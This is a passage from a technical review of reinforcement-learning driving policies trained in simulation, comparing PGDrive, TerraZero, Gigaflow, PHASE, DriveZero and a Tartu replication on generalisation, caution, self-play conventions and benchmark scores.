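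In *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2020) studied how many different scenes an agent needs to train on. Their simulator, PGDrive, randomly assembles roads from seven types of block, including curves, ramps and roundabouts. It fills them with IDM cars and randomly sets each car's target speed and driving style, aggressive or conservative. The researchers trained agents on between 1 and 1,000 scenes, then tested them on unseen scenes. An agent trained on a single scene drove well there but badly elsewhere. With more training scenes, agents succeeded more often and crashed less on new roads, until they did about as well there as on familiar ones.

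In a second experiment, they scattered fixed and moving obstacles on the road and counted each crash as a cost of 1, without ending the episode. Policies trained on a few scenes crashed rarely in those scenes and often in new ones. Li, Peng and colleagues named this problem safety generalisation. They compared a fixed crash penalty with one that training adjusts by itself:

max over θ, min over λ ≥ 0, of E[R − λ(C − d)]

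R is the total reward, C is the number of crashes, d is the number of crashes allowed per episode, set at 3, and λ is the penalty per crash. The penalty rises while the policy crashes more than three times per episode and falls when it crashes less often. Adjusting the penalty this way roughly halved the number of crashes in new scenes, but policies trained on few scenes still crashed much more in the test than in training.

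A policy can evidently memorise where obstacles are instead of learning to avoid them. But every agent in this experiment trained with obstacles, so the results show the effect of varying the scenes, not the effect of the obstacles themselves. The researchers did vary traffic density on its own. One agent always trained with one car per 100 metres of lane, and another trained with anything from none to four. The second drove better at every density tested, including five and six cars per 100 metres, which neither had met in training.

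In another PGDrive experiment, agents that practised each type of block separately, in 300 one-block scenes, learned those scenes but did poorly on roads made of three blocks. Agents trained on 100 three-block roads did better on such roads. Similarly, training with a wreck on an empty straight road may not prepare an agent well for a wreck just beyond a busy slip road, though PGDrive's experiments did not include that case.

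### Training on emergencies alone

*Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making* (Abdelhamid, Vater and Ajanovic, 2025) comes closest to isolating the effect of particular events. The researchers scripted three motorway emergencies modelled on a United Nations regulation for automated lane-keeping: the car ahead brakes; a car cuts in and then brakes; and, in a "cut-out", the car ahead swerves into another lane and exposes a second car that is slowing rapidly. The learned policy picks manoeuvres, such as a lane change or hard braking, and conventional software carries them out. The researchers removed scenes that required a lane change in less than 6.5 seconds, because the software needs that long to complete one.

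They trained agents on different sets of scenes and counted how often each reached its goal. The recorded traffic came from German motorways.

| Training | Recorded traffic | Car ahead brakes | Cut-in | Cut-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: keep lane and speed | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| None: random manoeuvres | 64% | 53% | 46% | 24.5% |
| Recorded traffic only | 88% | 52% | 61.5% | 16% |
| Braking only | 70% | 95.5% | 57.5% | 56.5% |
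| Cut-ins only | 68% | 62.5% | 69.5% | 25.5% |
| Cut-outs only | 68% | 62.5% | 56% | 61.5% |
| All three emergencies | 70% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 54% |
| All three, including easy cases | 76% | 86% | 68% | 60% |
| All three, easy cases and recorded traffic | 82% | 94.5% | 69.5% | 75% |

A car that ignored other traffic reached its goal in 92 per cent of the recorded scenes, so ordinary motorway traffic hardly tests a policy's reactions. Agents also learn few reactions from it. The agent trained only on recordings succeeded in 16 per cent of the cut-outs, fewer than an agent that chose manoeuvres at random.

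The agent trained only on the three emergencies, by contrast, did worse in recorded scenes. It reached its goal in 70 per cent of them, 18 points below the agent trained on recordings. Adding easy cases, in which the car could safely keep its lane and speed, raised that figure to 76 per cent, and adding recorded traffic raised it to 82. Both additions also improved the results in the emergencies. Perhaps the agent learned from uneventful scenes when it didn't need to act, as the theory of rare events would suggest.

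The drop in recorded traffic looks like overcaution, but the table isn't enough to confirm this. A failure could be a collision, a departure from the road, a standstill or a timeout, and needless lane changes could cause some of these as easily as needless braking. The other cars follow fixed paths, so they never brake for the agent. The recorded test set has only 50 scenes, so a difference of 18 percentage points amounts to nine scenes.

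### Risk measures and contingency plans in random traffic

A designer who cannot foresee every dangerous driver may prefer to change how the policy weighs its options. *Evaluating the Robustness of DQN and QR-DQN in Traffic Simulation* (Toadere, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested this approach on a three-lane motorway in highway-env. The network predicted 50 possible outcomes for each action, ranked from worst to best. The standard agent picked the action with the best average over all 50, while two risk-averse agents averaged only the worst 20 or the worst 5. These smaller averages estimate the conditional value at risk at levels of 0.4 and 0.1.

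All the agents trained in ordinary traffic. In the same kind of traffic, the standard agent crashed in 15.4 per cent of episodes and the most risk-averse agent in 5.7 per cent. Toadere then replaced the other cars with a type that highway-env labels aggressive, which the agents had never met. The standard agent crashed in 25.0 per cent of these episodes, and the agent that averaged the worst 20 outcomes crashed in 20.1 per cent. The most risk-averse agent crashed in 13.0 per cent, about half the standard agent's rate but more than double its own rate in ordinary traffic. When Toadere instead raised the density of ordinary traffic by half, the agents crashed in 81 to 87 per cent of episodes, and risk aversion made almost no difference.

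These averages cover five training runs with 1,000 test episodes each, which is more careful than much of the work in this area. The comparison isolates the effect of the risk measure. No agent trained with aggressive drivers, so the results do not show how such drivers affect a policy during training. Among aggressive drivers, the most risk-averse agent earned slightly more reward than the standard one, 29.6 against 28.3, but the thesis does not list speeds or gaps, so it is unclear how much progress the cautious agents gave up. The reward also penalizes crashes lightly, subtracting 1 point for a collision while giving 0.4 points per step for driving at top speed.

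*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports speeds and standstills at an intersection without traffic lights. The other cars follow a version of IDM that looks two seconds ahead and yields according to right of way. The ego vehicle's policy maximises the average of the worst quarter of outcomes, as estimated by five networks. A safety filter then checks each action. It takes the squared distance to every nearby car, subtracts a squared safety margin, and limits how fast the result may shrink. If the policy's action would break that limit, the filter substitutes the closest action that respects it. The more the five networks' risk estimates differ, the stricter the filter becomes.

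The table compares one version of this system with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and with Recovery RL, which switches to a backup policy when its risk estimate exceeds a threshold. Violations are collisions and breaches of traffic rules. Frozen episodes are those in which the car ran out of time because it made too little progress.

| Method | Reached destination | Violation | Frozen | Average speed |
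|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 75.4% | 21.1% | 3.5% | 8.5 m/s |
| Recovery RL | 43.0% | 15.0% | 42.0% | 6.5 m/s |
| Li, Yu and colleagues | 92.3% | 4.5% | 3.2% | 7.3 m/s |

The new system drove 14 per cent more slowly than soft actor-critic but froze no more often. Its closest approach to another car averaged 6.3 metres, compared with 2.1 metres for soft actor-critic. Recovery RL made far less progress than the new system and still committed more than three times as many violations, so a timid policy is not necessarily a safe one. In a harder test, a left turn across traffic that was 50 per cent denser, the new system's violation rate rose to 7.9 per cent and its share of frozen episodes to 5.8 per cent. Soft actor-critic's violation rate was 35.3 per cent.

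These results show that two policies can learn from similar traffic and end up with very different degrees of caution. Because the results are for a complete system, they do not separate the effect of the risk measure from that of the filter. They also do not isolate the effect of random events, since the methods trained in the same kind of traffic.

The junction experiment in *Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning* supports the same point. Its fast and slow policies both trained with the other drivers' temperaments fixed at one setting, so exposure to varied drivers cannot explain why the slow policy handled many more combinations in the test. With the better-trained version of the slow policy, the planner had no collisions in any combination the researchers sampled. But it predicted the other cars' behavior using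 the same two scripts, cooperative and aggressive, that controlled them, and on a real road it would have to estimate the scripts too.

### TerraZero's hazards and training recipe

TerraZero, a system Wu and colleagues published in July 2026, includes a much wider range of scripted hazards. It takes only the road layout from recorded data and fills each map with a mix of hazards that changes from episode to episode. Crashed cars appear in four arrangements: scattered evenly over a disc, lined up in a rear-end chain, joined in a T-shaped side-on collision, or fanned out from a point. Construction zones have cones in a grid, in a diagonal taper or across a whole lane, sometimes with a worker standing among them. Pedestrians use crossings alone, in packs or in opposing streams, and jaywalkers walk straight across the road between crossings. There are also parked vehicles and loose debris.

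TerraZero combines scripted traffic with self-play. Some of the moving cars follow IDM, a car-following formula whose settings are rescaled for default, assertive and cautious modes. Other scripted cars use a planner similar to PDM-Closed, which simulates several candidate paths and picks the one that scores best on progress, comfort and safety. The remaining cars run copies of the policy being trained.

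The policy receives the position, size, heading, speed and type of up to 20 nearby road users. The input does not label cars as wrecked or drivers as assertive, and the network has no memory. In theory, such a policy should respond partly to the average temperament of the drivers it encountered in training, and to an individual driver's temperament only as far as current positions and speeds reveal it.

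Training starts from random weights and uses no human driving data. It uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far one update can change the policy. The network has about 3.5 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on 16 server-grade graphics processors.

The first is a random penalty for crashing. Each agent loses α + 0.1v points in a collision, where v is its speed in metres per second and α is a number between 0 and 3 that the simulator draws at the start of the episode. A crash at 10 m/s therefore loses an agent 1 point if α = 0 and 4 points if α = 3, while reaching its goal earns it 1 point. The policy receives α as an input, so a single network learns to drive boldly when α is low and carefully when it is high. Copies of that network drive many of the other cars, so the traffic includes both bold and careful drivers in addition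 to the scripted modes.

Training also concentrates on surprising experience. For each stretch of driving, the program adds up how far the results of the actions were from the network's predictions, then samples stretches with a probability p proportional to that sum raised to the power 0.85. Crashes and narrow escapes should therefore come up more often than uneventful driving. To limit the resulting bias, the program weights each sampled stretch by (Np)^−β, where N is the number of stretches and β rises from 0.85 to about 0.98 during training. A β of 1 would give the full theoretical correction. The weighting corrects only for how stretches are sampled, so wrecks and jaywalkers that the designers made more common than on real roads remain overrepresented.

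Finally, the simulator varies its own properties between episodes so that the policy cannot rely on any one setting, a technique called domain randomisation. It scales each car's top speed, acceleration limit, throttle response and steering response by factors between 0.5 and 1.5, and varies the number and size of vehicles. It also hides the goal from 30 per cent of the learning vehicles, which must then keep driving sensibly along the road.

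### TerraZero's scores and the missing comparison

TerraZero scored 94.19 on val14, which tests common driving situations, the highest score among the planners Wu and colleagues compared. Gigaflow, which learned by self-play without staged crash clusters or construction zones, was second with 93.8, and PDM-Closed scored 92.13. Training on accident scenes is therefore not necessary for a high score in ordinary traffic, and it did not prevent TerraZero from achieving one.

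TerraZero's lead is larger on InterPlan, a test that includes wrecks, roadworks and jaywalkers. It scored 70.87 on the standard 80 scenes, while the best earlier planner, the rule-based SPDM, scored 63.66. The 7.2-point difference is equivalent to turning about six of the 80 scenes from complete failures into perfect runs. On the larger set of 335 scenes, TerraZero scored 71.31 and the best earlier learned planner scored 61.82, so its lead does not depend on which 80 scenes were chosen.

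Wu and colleagues credit the generated hazards for this result, and they argue that model size cannot explain it because some of the planners TerraZero beat use language models with 7 billion parameters. Their explanation is plausible but untested. They did not run an ablation, which would mean training a version of TerraZero without the crash clusters, or without any other kind of scripted hazard, and measuring how much the score fell. The gain could equally come from self-play, the random rewards, the sampling method or the amount of training, all of which also set TerraZero apart from some or all of its rivals.

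A seemingly unrelated setting, the number of candidate paths SPDM considers at each step, has a large effect on its score. SPDM scored 63.66 points with 60 candidates but 42.00 with 15, with no additional training between the two tests. The difference is three times as large as TerraZero's lead.

The training scenes also resemble the test scenes. Wu and colleagues point out that TerraZero's policy had already trained on the kinds of hazard in InterPlan. Its training maps came from nuPlan, as InterPlan's scenes do. The policy had not trained on the test scenes, so its score is evidence that it learned more than a set of fixed positions. But the score is weak evidence that training with wrecks and cones would prepare a policy for other kinds of hazard, such as a fallen tree or a police officer directing traffic. Training a policy without one type of hazard and then testing it on that type would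 measure this directly.

### Slow progress and caution

The policy's component scores fell unevenly between ordinary and unusual scenes:

| Component of the score | val14 | InterPlan, 335 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress along the route | 92.9 | 67.1 |
| No at-fault collision | 99.0 | 95.5 |
| Time-to-collision | 95.6 | 93.4 |
| Driving in the right direction | 99.5 | 88.8 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 99.4 | 97.3 |

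In unusual scenes, the policy's progress fell much more than its safety. Caution could explain this, since waiting behind a wreck reduces progress and prevents collisions. So could an inability to find a way past the wreck, or a missed lane change that takes the policy off its route. Some of the loss is also unavoidable, because even an excellent driver slows down for a jaywalker or waits for oncoming traffic before going round an obstacle. The scores don't include such a driver for comparison.

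The driving-direction score fell by 11 points, probably because the car entered the oncoming lane more often, which hints that the policy is not simply overcautious. Entering that lane may be the only way forward in some InterPlan scenes, such as those with a stopped vehicle to pass. The policy showed no sign of overcaution in ordinary traffic either: on val14 it made more progress than PDM-Closed (92.9 against 90.3) and scored better on avoiding at-fault collisions (99.0 against 97.9). A version trained without accident scenes might have been even less cautious, but nobody has trained one.

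The policy receives the penalty for crashing as an input, so researchers can make it more or less cautious after training by changing that number. Wu and colleagues set such inputs separately for val14 and InterPlan, so the policy's caution in each test depends partly on their settings and only partly on what it encountered in training. Running the same scenes at several settings would show how much safety improves for a given loss of progress. Measuring following distance, waiting time and speed past the wreck would show what form the caution takes.

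Wu and colleagues used the same recipe to train a related network that controls cars, cyclists and pedestrians. They tested it on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which measures how closely simulated road users match recorded ones. In the 2024 edition, its vehicles scored 0.740 for realism, almost the same as the 0.741 of SPACeR, a self-play system guided by a model of human driving. Their collision rate was 0.006, compared with 0.036 for SPACeR. Their speeds were less lifelike, scoring 0.27 for speed match in the 2023 edition, where recorded human driving scored 0.56. This score does not show whether the vehicles drove slower or faster than humans, so it cannot be used to tell whether they were more cautious.

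### Transfer across cities

Wu and colleagues also tested how well policies drive in new places. They trained five policies, for fewer steps than the main one, on different sets of maps: the Waymo collection, all of nuPlan, nuPlan's American cities, Las Vegas alone, and five artificial towns from CARLA. Each policy then drove on Waymo roads and in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore without further training. Two matrices show the results, one for realism and one for safety, both scored from 0 to 1. The safety score is the worst of four components, including collisions and time-to-collision. In the safety test, the other cars replay recorded paths.

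Training maps had little effect on the scores. Averaged over the five test locations, realism ranged from 0.720 to 0.731 and safety from 0.722 to 0.740. In Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, the policy trained on American cities scored 0.747 for realism, and the policy whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. Scores differed much more between test locations. Average safety was 0.544 in Las Vegas and between 0.82 and 0.83 in the other three nuPlan cities, and the policy trained only in Las Vegas had no advantage there. Each policy was tested on about 100 scenes per location, so small differences mean little.

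The policy trained on CARLA's five towns had by far the fewest maps, yet it stayed within 0.018 of the best average on both measures. In PGDrive, agents trained on a few scenes did badly on new ones. The results probably differ because a TerraZero map offers much more variety than a PGDrive scene. A PGDrive scene combines one short road with one starting arrangement of traffic, so an agent trained on a single scene meets the same combination repeatedly. TerraZero changes the traffic, starting points, goals and hazards in every episode, so even one town supplies a practically endless number of scenes.

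Wu and colleagues conclude that robustness comes from this randomisation rather than from the maps. Their matrices support the claim about the maps, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of randomisation because all five policies trained with it. The tests also used recorded city traffic, with no staged wrecks or roadworks. Measuring what the accident scenes contribute to robustness would require keeping the maps fixed and varying the events.

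## Experiments in which the traffic is made of learning agents

A scripted driver behaves the same way throughout training, so a policy can learn that driver's habits and come to depend on them. In self-play, copies of the policy drive the other cars, so the traffic changes as the policy improves. TerraZero mixes these copies with scripted cars, while other systems fill whole towns with copies. Self-play doesn't require written rules for aggressive drivers, but someone still has to decide what each driver is rewarded for.

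### How Gigaflow trains its drivers

Apple ran one of the largest experiments of this kind. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes its simulator, Gigaflow, which runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors. Each world is a town with one to 150 road users. The towns come from eight synthetic maps that the program stretches, skews and mirrors into 128 variants.

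At the start of an episode, the program scatters the road users over the map and gives each one a destination. It randomly picks each one's length (between 0.8 and 7 metres), top speed, and response to the throttle and steering. It also randomly picks each one's reward weights, which set the penalties for crashing, running a red light, braking hard or driving in the wrong direction.

A single network drives every road user in every simulated world. Every 0.3 seconds, it receives each road user's destination, weights and surroundings, including the positions, sizes and velocities of up to 20 others, and selects one of 12 ways to change that road user's speed and direction. Training updates the network with data from all the road users, so they drive slightly better in the next round.

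As in TerraZero, different weights produce different drivers. Some are cautious, others are likely to run red lights, and a very few drive against traffic. No road user can see another's weights or destination, so a driver with a green light cannot be sure a crossing car will stop.

Gigaflow also adds random events. Up to 5 per cent of drivers occasionally cannot see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent sometimes brake sharply for no reason. Between these lapses they drive normally, so nearby cars cannot identify them in advance. Training excludes the erratic drivers' own experience, so the policy learns to cope with them without learning to drive like them. In a fifth of episodes all the traffic lights are off, and in the rest some are missing or stuck on green.

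The erratic drivers are meant to produce a defensive driver that stays safe even when other people don't cooperate. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report no ablation that removes the erratic drivers, so how much they contribute is unknown.

### Training on surprises

Once the policy drives tolerably well, most of what happens in the 38,400 worlds is cars following their lanes, and the rarity problem returns. Gigaflow deals with it by advantage filtering, which discards experience that holds no surprise. A second network, called the critic, predicts the total reward V that a road user will collect from its present situation. The advantage of an action measures how much better things turned out than the critic predicted. In its simplest form it is

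advantage = r + γV(next situation) − V(present situation),

where r is the reward for the step and γ is the discount factor. Gigaflow blends this difference over several later steps. It then throws away every sample whose advantage, positive or negative, is smaller than 1 per cent of a running average of the largest one.

The filter removes about 80 per cent of all samples and raises training speed from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps a second. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compared versions trained with and without it, each using about 30 per cent of the full computing budget. The unfiltered version levelled off at a substantially lower score than the filtered one on one set of CARLA routes. In self-play, it ran out of time on up to 5 per cent of its goals.

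In principle, the filter can also make a policy too cautious. In the earlier overtaking example, a safe pass earns 2 points and a crash brings the total to −98. If one attempt in 200 ends in a crash, a policy that always overtakes earns 1.5 points on average. If the critic predicts this correctly, a safe pass beats the prediction by 0.5 and a crash falls short of it by 99.5. Crashes set the maximum, which puts the threshold at about 1, so the program keeps the crashes and discards the safe passes. The policy then drifts towards waiting, even though overtaking is worth more.

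The drift limits itself because the critic's prediction falls as the policy waits more often. Once the policy overtakes in fewer than two thirds of encounters, a safe pass exceeds the prediction by enough to get through the filter again. Nobody has measured whether such a bias affected Gigaflow. The version trained without the filter missed goals, which suggests that the filter helped the policy make progress overall.

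### Results in unfamiliar traffic

A full training run takes less than ten days and covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving at an average of 19 km/h. The trained policy then drove in three other simulators without further training. On CARLA's standard testing routes it scored 93 out of 100, against 90 for the best hand-built driver. On two other sets of CARLA routes it led by 99 to 92 and 92 to 83. On val14 it scored 93.8, against a previous best of 92.2. In Waymax it collided in 0.43 per cent of scenes, about a tenth of the rate for the best of Waymax's original baseline agents.

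Some of these margins overstate the policy's advantage. Gigaflow's training maps were distorted versions of CARLA's own, so the CARLA routes tested the policy on unfamiliar traffic more than on unfamiliar roads. For Waymax, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues corrected a fault in the simulated cars but took the rival scores from the original publication, so the correction may account for part of the gap.

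The researchers also reviewed each of the policy's 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. In 55.6 per cent of the collisions, a simulated car did something the policy could not have escaped, such as swerving straight into it. In another 41.7 per cent, the scene began with two road users already overlapping. That left five collisions that the researchers considered both avoidable and the policy's fault. In one of these, the policy was trying to get away from a car approaching fast from behind.

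On val14 the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes, and the reviewers blamed it for none of them. Nine resulted from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, such as a road user appearing inside the car's outline. In four, a pedestrian on a fixed path walked into the car while it was standing still or taking evasive action. In the last two, another vehicle ran a red light.

The review gives good reason to think that these benchmarks can measure little further improvement. It can't be used to rank Gigaflow against its rivals, because nobody classified the rivals' collisions in the same way. The reviewers were also judging their own system.

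### A cut-in, a stopped car, a tailgater and a blocked road

To examine the policy's reactions more closely, the researchers placed it next to a single scripted car that either kept a constant speed or did something unexpected. When the scripted car cut in aggressively, the policy changed lanes to avoid it. When a car ahead stopped in the road, the policy overtook it. When a tailgater accelerated behind it, the policy moved briefly into the oncoming lane and let the tailgater through. When turning left across traffic, it waited unless the oncoming car yielded.

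The policy planned further ahead when roads were blocked, and chose another route when there was an obstruction 156 metres away. In another test, an accident closed all but one lane of a motorway, so several lanes of cars had to merge. After a billion training steps, only cars in the right-hand lane got through. After 10 billion, cars from the far left sometimes got through, and after 100 billion every car did so reliably, with no incidents.

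These tests separately cover the two hazards in this report's opening example, a wreck ahead and a tailgater behind. The policy responded sensibly in each test, although it had never trained on a scripted version of the scene. But the single-car tests are illustrations without success rates. In the motorway test, copies of the same policy drove all the cars, so it shows that the copies can merge with one another. A human driver in the next lane might not leave the gap that a copy would.

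### Seventeen and a half years between incidents

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that a Gigaflow car drives for 17.5 years, or more than 3 million kilometres, before it hits something or leaves the road. That is more than three times the average distance between police-reported crashes in the United States, which they cite for comparison, but the two figures come from very different traffic.

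For this test, the researchers removed the noise from the cars' responses to their controls and cut the number of cars to 50 per world. They let the policy act 15 times a second instead of about three, and made it see every vehicle as 10 centimetres wider on each side. Traffic lights worked normally. Most importantly, they set every driver's reward weights to put safety first. The result is useful for evaluating a traffic simulator because it shows how rarely cautious copies of the same policy hit each other under good conditions, but it does not measure safety among reckless drivers or drivers controlled by different policies.

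The Waymax review found five at-fault collisions in 44,097 scenes of eight seconds each, or about one every 20 hours of driving. This isn't an estimate of road safety either, because the scenes were busy and full of recording errors, and a few bad starts weigh heavily in such short clips. Still, the same policy averaged 17.5 years between incidents in traffic made up of its own cautious copies, and less than a day in the Waymax scenes.

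### The Tartu attempt

In August 2026, Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu in Estonia published an attempt to build on Gigaflow's method. They trained their policy on a detailed map of Tartu because they plan to put it on a real car there. They compared a Transformer, which relates every nearby object to every other but uses only information from the present moment, with a Deep Sets network, which summarises the objects more crudely but has a memory.

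| | Gigaflow | Tartu, Transformer | Tartu, Deep Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6 million | 0.64 million | 0.60 million |
| Simulated driving | 9,500 years | 57 years | 630 years |
| Score on CARLA testing routes | 93 | 29 | 30 |
| Score on CARLA LAV routes | 99 | 17 | 27 |
| Score on CARLA Longest6 routes | 92 | 23 | 18 |
| Scenes with a collision in Waymax | 0.43% | 2.20% | 4.32% |

Crashes explain little of the gap in the CARLA scores. The Transformer had 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian across all three sets of routes, a record broadly similar to Gigaflow's. It lost most of its points by going the wrong way at junctions, getting stuck, and breaking rules at stop signs and traffic lights.

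Sisask and colleagues watched 110 red-light violations and attributed about 84 per cent of them to a mismatch between the two simulators. Their own simulator penalised a car for touching the stop line on red, while CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light changes. In the other 16 per cent, the policy bypassed the stop line by using the oncoming lane. Gigaflow hardly ever ran red lights, although its lights and penalties seem to have been very similar, and Sisask and colleagues could not explain the difference.

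Other failures, including the standoffs with oncoming cars in the CARLA scenes, happened because the policy relied on other drivers to make room. In Waymax, 11 per cent of the 56 failures that the researchers reviewed happened because the policy moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it. In a further 14 per cent, a vehicle in front or to the side braked and the policy ran into it. A policy driving among copies of itself can often make such moves without crashing, because the copies have learned to get out of the way.

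The policy did not treat pedestrians consistently. When a pedestrian stood waiting at a crossing, it stopped in 39 per cent of 64 test scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, it passed behind them in 71 per cent of cases, stopped in 14 per cent and drove across in front of them in 15 per cent. The reward contained nothing about giving way to pedestrians, and those in training walked along fixed paths regardless of the traffic, so the policy learned to avoid hitting people but not to give way as they would expect.

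### How far a careful driver can protect itself

The Tartu training records also show that drivers who were nearly indifferent to collisions were involved in a disproportionate share of them. Each driver's collision weight was a random number between 0 and 1. In the last tenth of the Transformer's training, 49 per cent of collisions involved a driver with a weight below 0.1. If drivers met at random, about 19 per cent of pairs would include such a driver, so these drivers were involved in crashes about two and a half times as often as chance would suggest. Pairs in which both weights were below 0.1 made up 1 per cent of all pairs but 8 per cent of collisions.

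If one driver gave little weight to crashing, the weight the other gave it made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a collision takes cooperation, and that one driver has limited influence alone. Some crashes with reckless drivers are beyond the careful driver's control, and repeating them in training cannot teach it to avoid them. The records do not show which crashes were of this kind and which a more skilful policy, with more training, would have avoided.

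The comparison with Gigaflow is also limited. The Tartu networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had between 1/170 and 1/15 as much experience. They had never seen CARLA's maps, on which Gigaflow had trained. They trained in squares 200 metres across with 32 moving or parked cars under the policy's control, while Gigaflow trained in whole towns with up to 150 road users. They received no penalty at stop lines, because the Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs.

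Sisask and colleagues also don't describe any equivalent of Gigaflow's blind and suddenly braking drivers. That could be one reason their policy relied so readily on other drivers, but the two systems differ in many other ways that could also explain it.

### The value of varied drivers and varied scenes

Simulated traffic has to be more varied on motorways than in towns, because motorway traffic ranges from crawling queues to fast, open lanes. Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, present PHASE, a system from the lorry-automation company PlusAI. One network drives both cars and articulated lorries. Each vehicle gets its own target speed, from 0 to 40 m/s, and its own limit on how sharply it may speed up or slow down.

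After training on artificial traffic on 22 stretches of American motorway, the PHASE policy drove in 512 scenes from exiD, a collection of recordings from German motorways. It reached its goal without causing a collision in 96.3 per cent of the scenes. An earlier self-play method, retrained on the same artificial traffic, did so in 26.6 per cent, or 43.7 per cent when it used PHASE's network.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* introduced that earlier method. Its agents reached 99.8 per cent of their goals in 10,000 unseen city scenes from Waymo's recordings. They were only partly robust to unfamiliar kinds of scene, but a few minutes of further training made them nearly perfect there. So a self-play method can work almost flawlessly in one kind of traffic and fail in another, even after retraining.

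Qiu and colleagues did not test whether PHASE's mixture of drivers accounts for the difference, since they trained no version in which all drivers were alike. Their ablations removed other parts of the system. Success fell to 91.9 per cent with a standard learning algorithm, to 87.3 per cent when crowded worlds could dominate the updates, and to 83.9 per cent without a gradual increase in difficulty. PHASE also penalises only the driver at fault in a collision, which its designers found important for stable training. The German recordings supplied the vehicles' starting positions, and the policy drove from there, so the test involved real motorway layouts but no human reactions.

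The benefit of varied scenes is much clearer. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained self-play policies on between 10 and 50,000 Waymo scenes. They tested each policy in the 200 most interactive scenes of a separate set, where the other road users replayed their recorded movements. The policy trained on 10 scenes caused a collision in 46.2 per cent of runs, compared with 7.6 per cent for the one trained on 1,000 and 4.9 per cent for the one trained on 50,000. Experiments with PGDrive's scripted traffic had shown the same pattern on a smaller scale.

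### Self-play against a single learner

*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, compares a driving policy trained alongside copies of itself with one that learned alone among scripted cars. If copies make better training partners than scripts, the first policy should perform better. Training takes place in simulations built from nuPlan recordings, where the other vehicles replay their recorded paths or follow IDM. Normally only the ego vehicle learns, but copies of the policy can control some of the other cars.

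On nuPlan, Xiaomi's researchers found that self-play brought only a small benefit. The version with a single learner scored 94.25 on val14, slightly more than Gigaflow. The researchers attribute the small difference to the test, in which background cars follow IDM, so handling natural interactions well doesn't raise the score. Their explanation is reasonable, and they acted on it by switching self-play on for the policy they put in real vehicles. But they report no side-by-side trial of the two versions in real traffic, so the advantage they expect there is still a judgement.

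A comparison by Cornelisse and colleagues suggests that which driving policies collide less depends on the traffic they are tested in. Policies that trained alone among replayed human drivers caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of scenes with replayed drivers, but in 0.8 to 1.2 per cent when copies of themselves drove the other cars. The best self-play policies in the comparison, which also had some human data, caused collisions in 0.6 to 0.8 per cent of replayed scenes, but their total collision rate in traffic made up of copies was 0.2 per cent or less.

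Each kind of policy did best in the traffic it had trained in, as in the Waymax experiment with IDM and replayed cars. Unlike recorded cars, real drivers react to the ego vehicle, but not in the way copies of it would. Neither result shows which policy would cope better with real drivers.

### Judging other drivers' temperaments

Random reward weights make it useful for a policy to infer what kind of driver it is dealing with, but how well it can do so depends on what it observes. Gigaflow's network has no memory and does not receive the other cars' accelerations. It can respond to a car's current high speed or short gap, but not to the fact that the same car ran a red light at the previous junction.

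Other systems keep more information about the past. DriveZero's policy receives five snapshots covering the last 0.8 seconds, enough to show whether a car is speeding up or drifting sideways. Cornelisse and colleagues' policy and Tartu's Deep Sets network both have a memory. The Tartu network collided twice as often in Waymax as the Transformer, which has no memory, but the two differ in too many other ways for this to show that memory caused the extra collisions.

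In Gigaflow's cut-in and tailgater tests, the policy reacts to what another car is doing at that moment. Neither these tests nor the other results above show that a network forms a belief about another driver's temperament. Researchers could test for this by presenting the same positions and speeds twice, once after the other car had driven patiently and once after it had cut someone off, and checking whether the policy left more room in the second case. A policy without memory would fail this test because its input would be the same both times.

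### Conventions that humans do not share

One objection to self-play is that agents trained only with copies of themselves may develop habits that work well with each other but badly with people. This hardly matters in chess, because a strong move is strong against anyone. But driving is partly a matter of coordination, and coordination problems can have several equally good solutions, so the agents may learn a different one from the one people use.

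Suppose two cars meet where parked vehicles leave room for only one. Going first earns 1 point if the other car waits, waiting earns nothing, and a crash loses 100. In many places, human drivers give way when the obstruction is on their side. Copies of a driving agent trained together could just as well settle on the opposite rule, since both rules avoid crashes and earn the same reward. If a car that had learned the opposite rule met a human driver, both would go or both would wait.

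Erratic drivers in training change this calculation. If a share ε of drivers ignores the copies' rule, relying on the rule earns (1 − ε) − 100ε on average, which is negative once ε exceeds one in 101. So when about 1 per cent of drivers are unreliable, it is worth checking that the other car is slowing down. A policy trained among such drivers could learn to check, and should then avoid the crash with the human driver. It would still get stuck when both cars waited, because random lapses in the traffic cannot teach it which conventions people follow.

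In the Tartu experiments, Sisask and colleagues set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed. Copies of the policy drove both cars and never collided. But in 59 per cent of the scenes the car on the main road gave way, contrary to the rule that human drivers would apply. Hiding the line that marks the side road's duty to yield changed the outcome in only one scene. The copies were evidently coordinating by position and speed, partly because the reward did not depend on which car had priority.

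Gigaflow's benchmark results are weaker evidence against the objection than they seem. The paper's abstract describes the policy as driving "amidst human drivers" in recorded scenes, but versions of IDM controlled the other vehicles' speeds in the tests. The recordings supplied those vehicles' starting positions and, in Waymax, their paths. The policy can clearly handle drivers that are not its copies, but IDM brakes for a car ahead whatever convention that car follows, so the tests would rarely have penalized an unusual convention about who goes first.

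### Adding a little human driving

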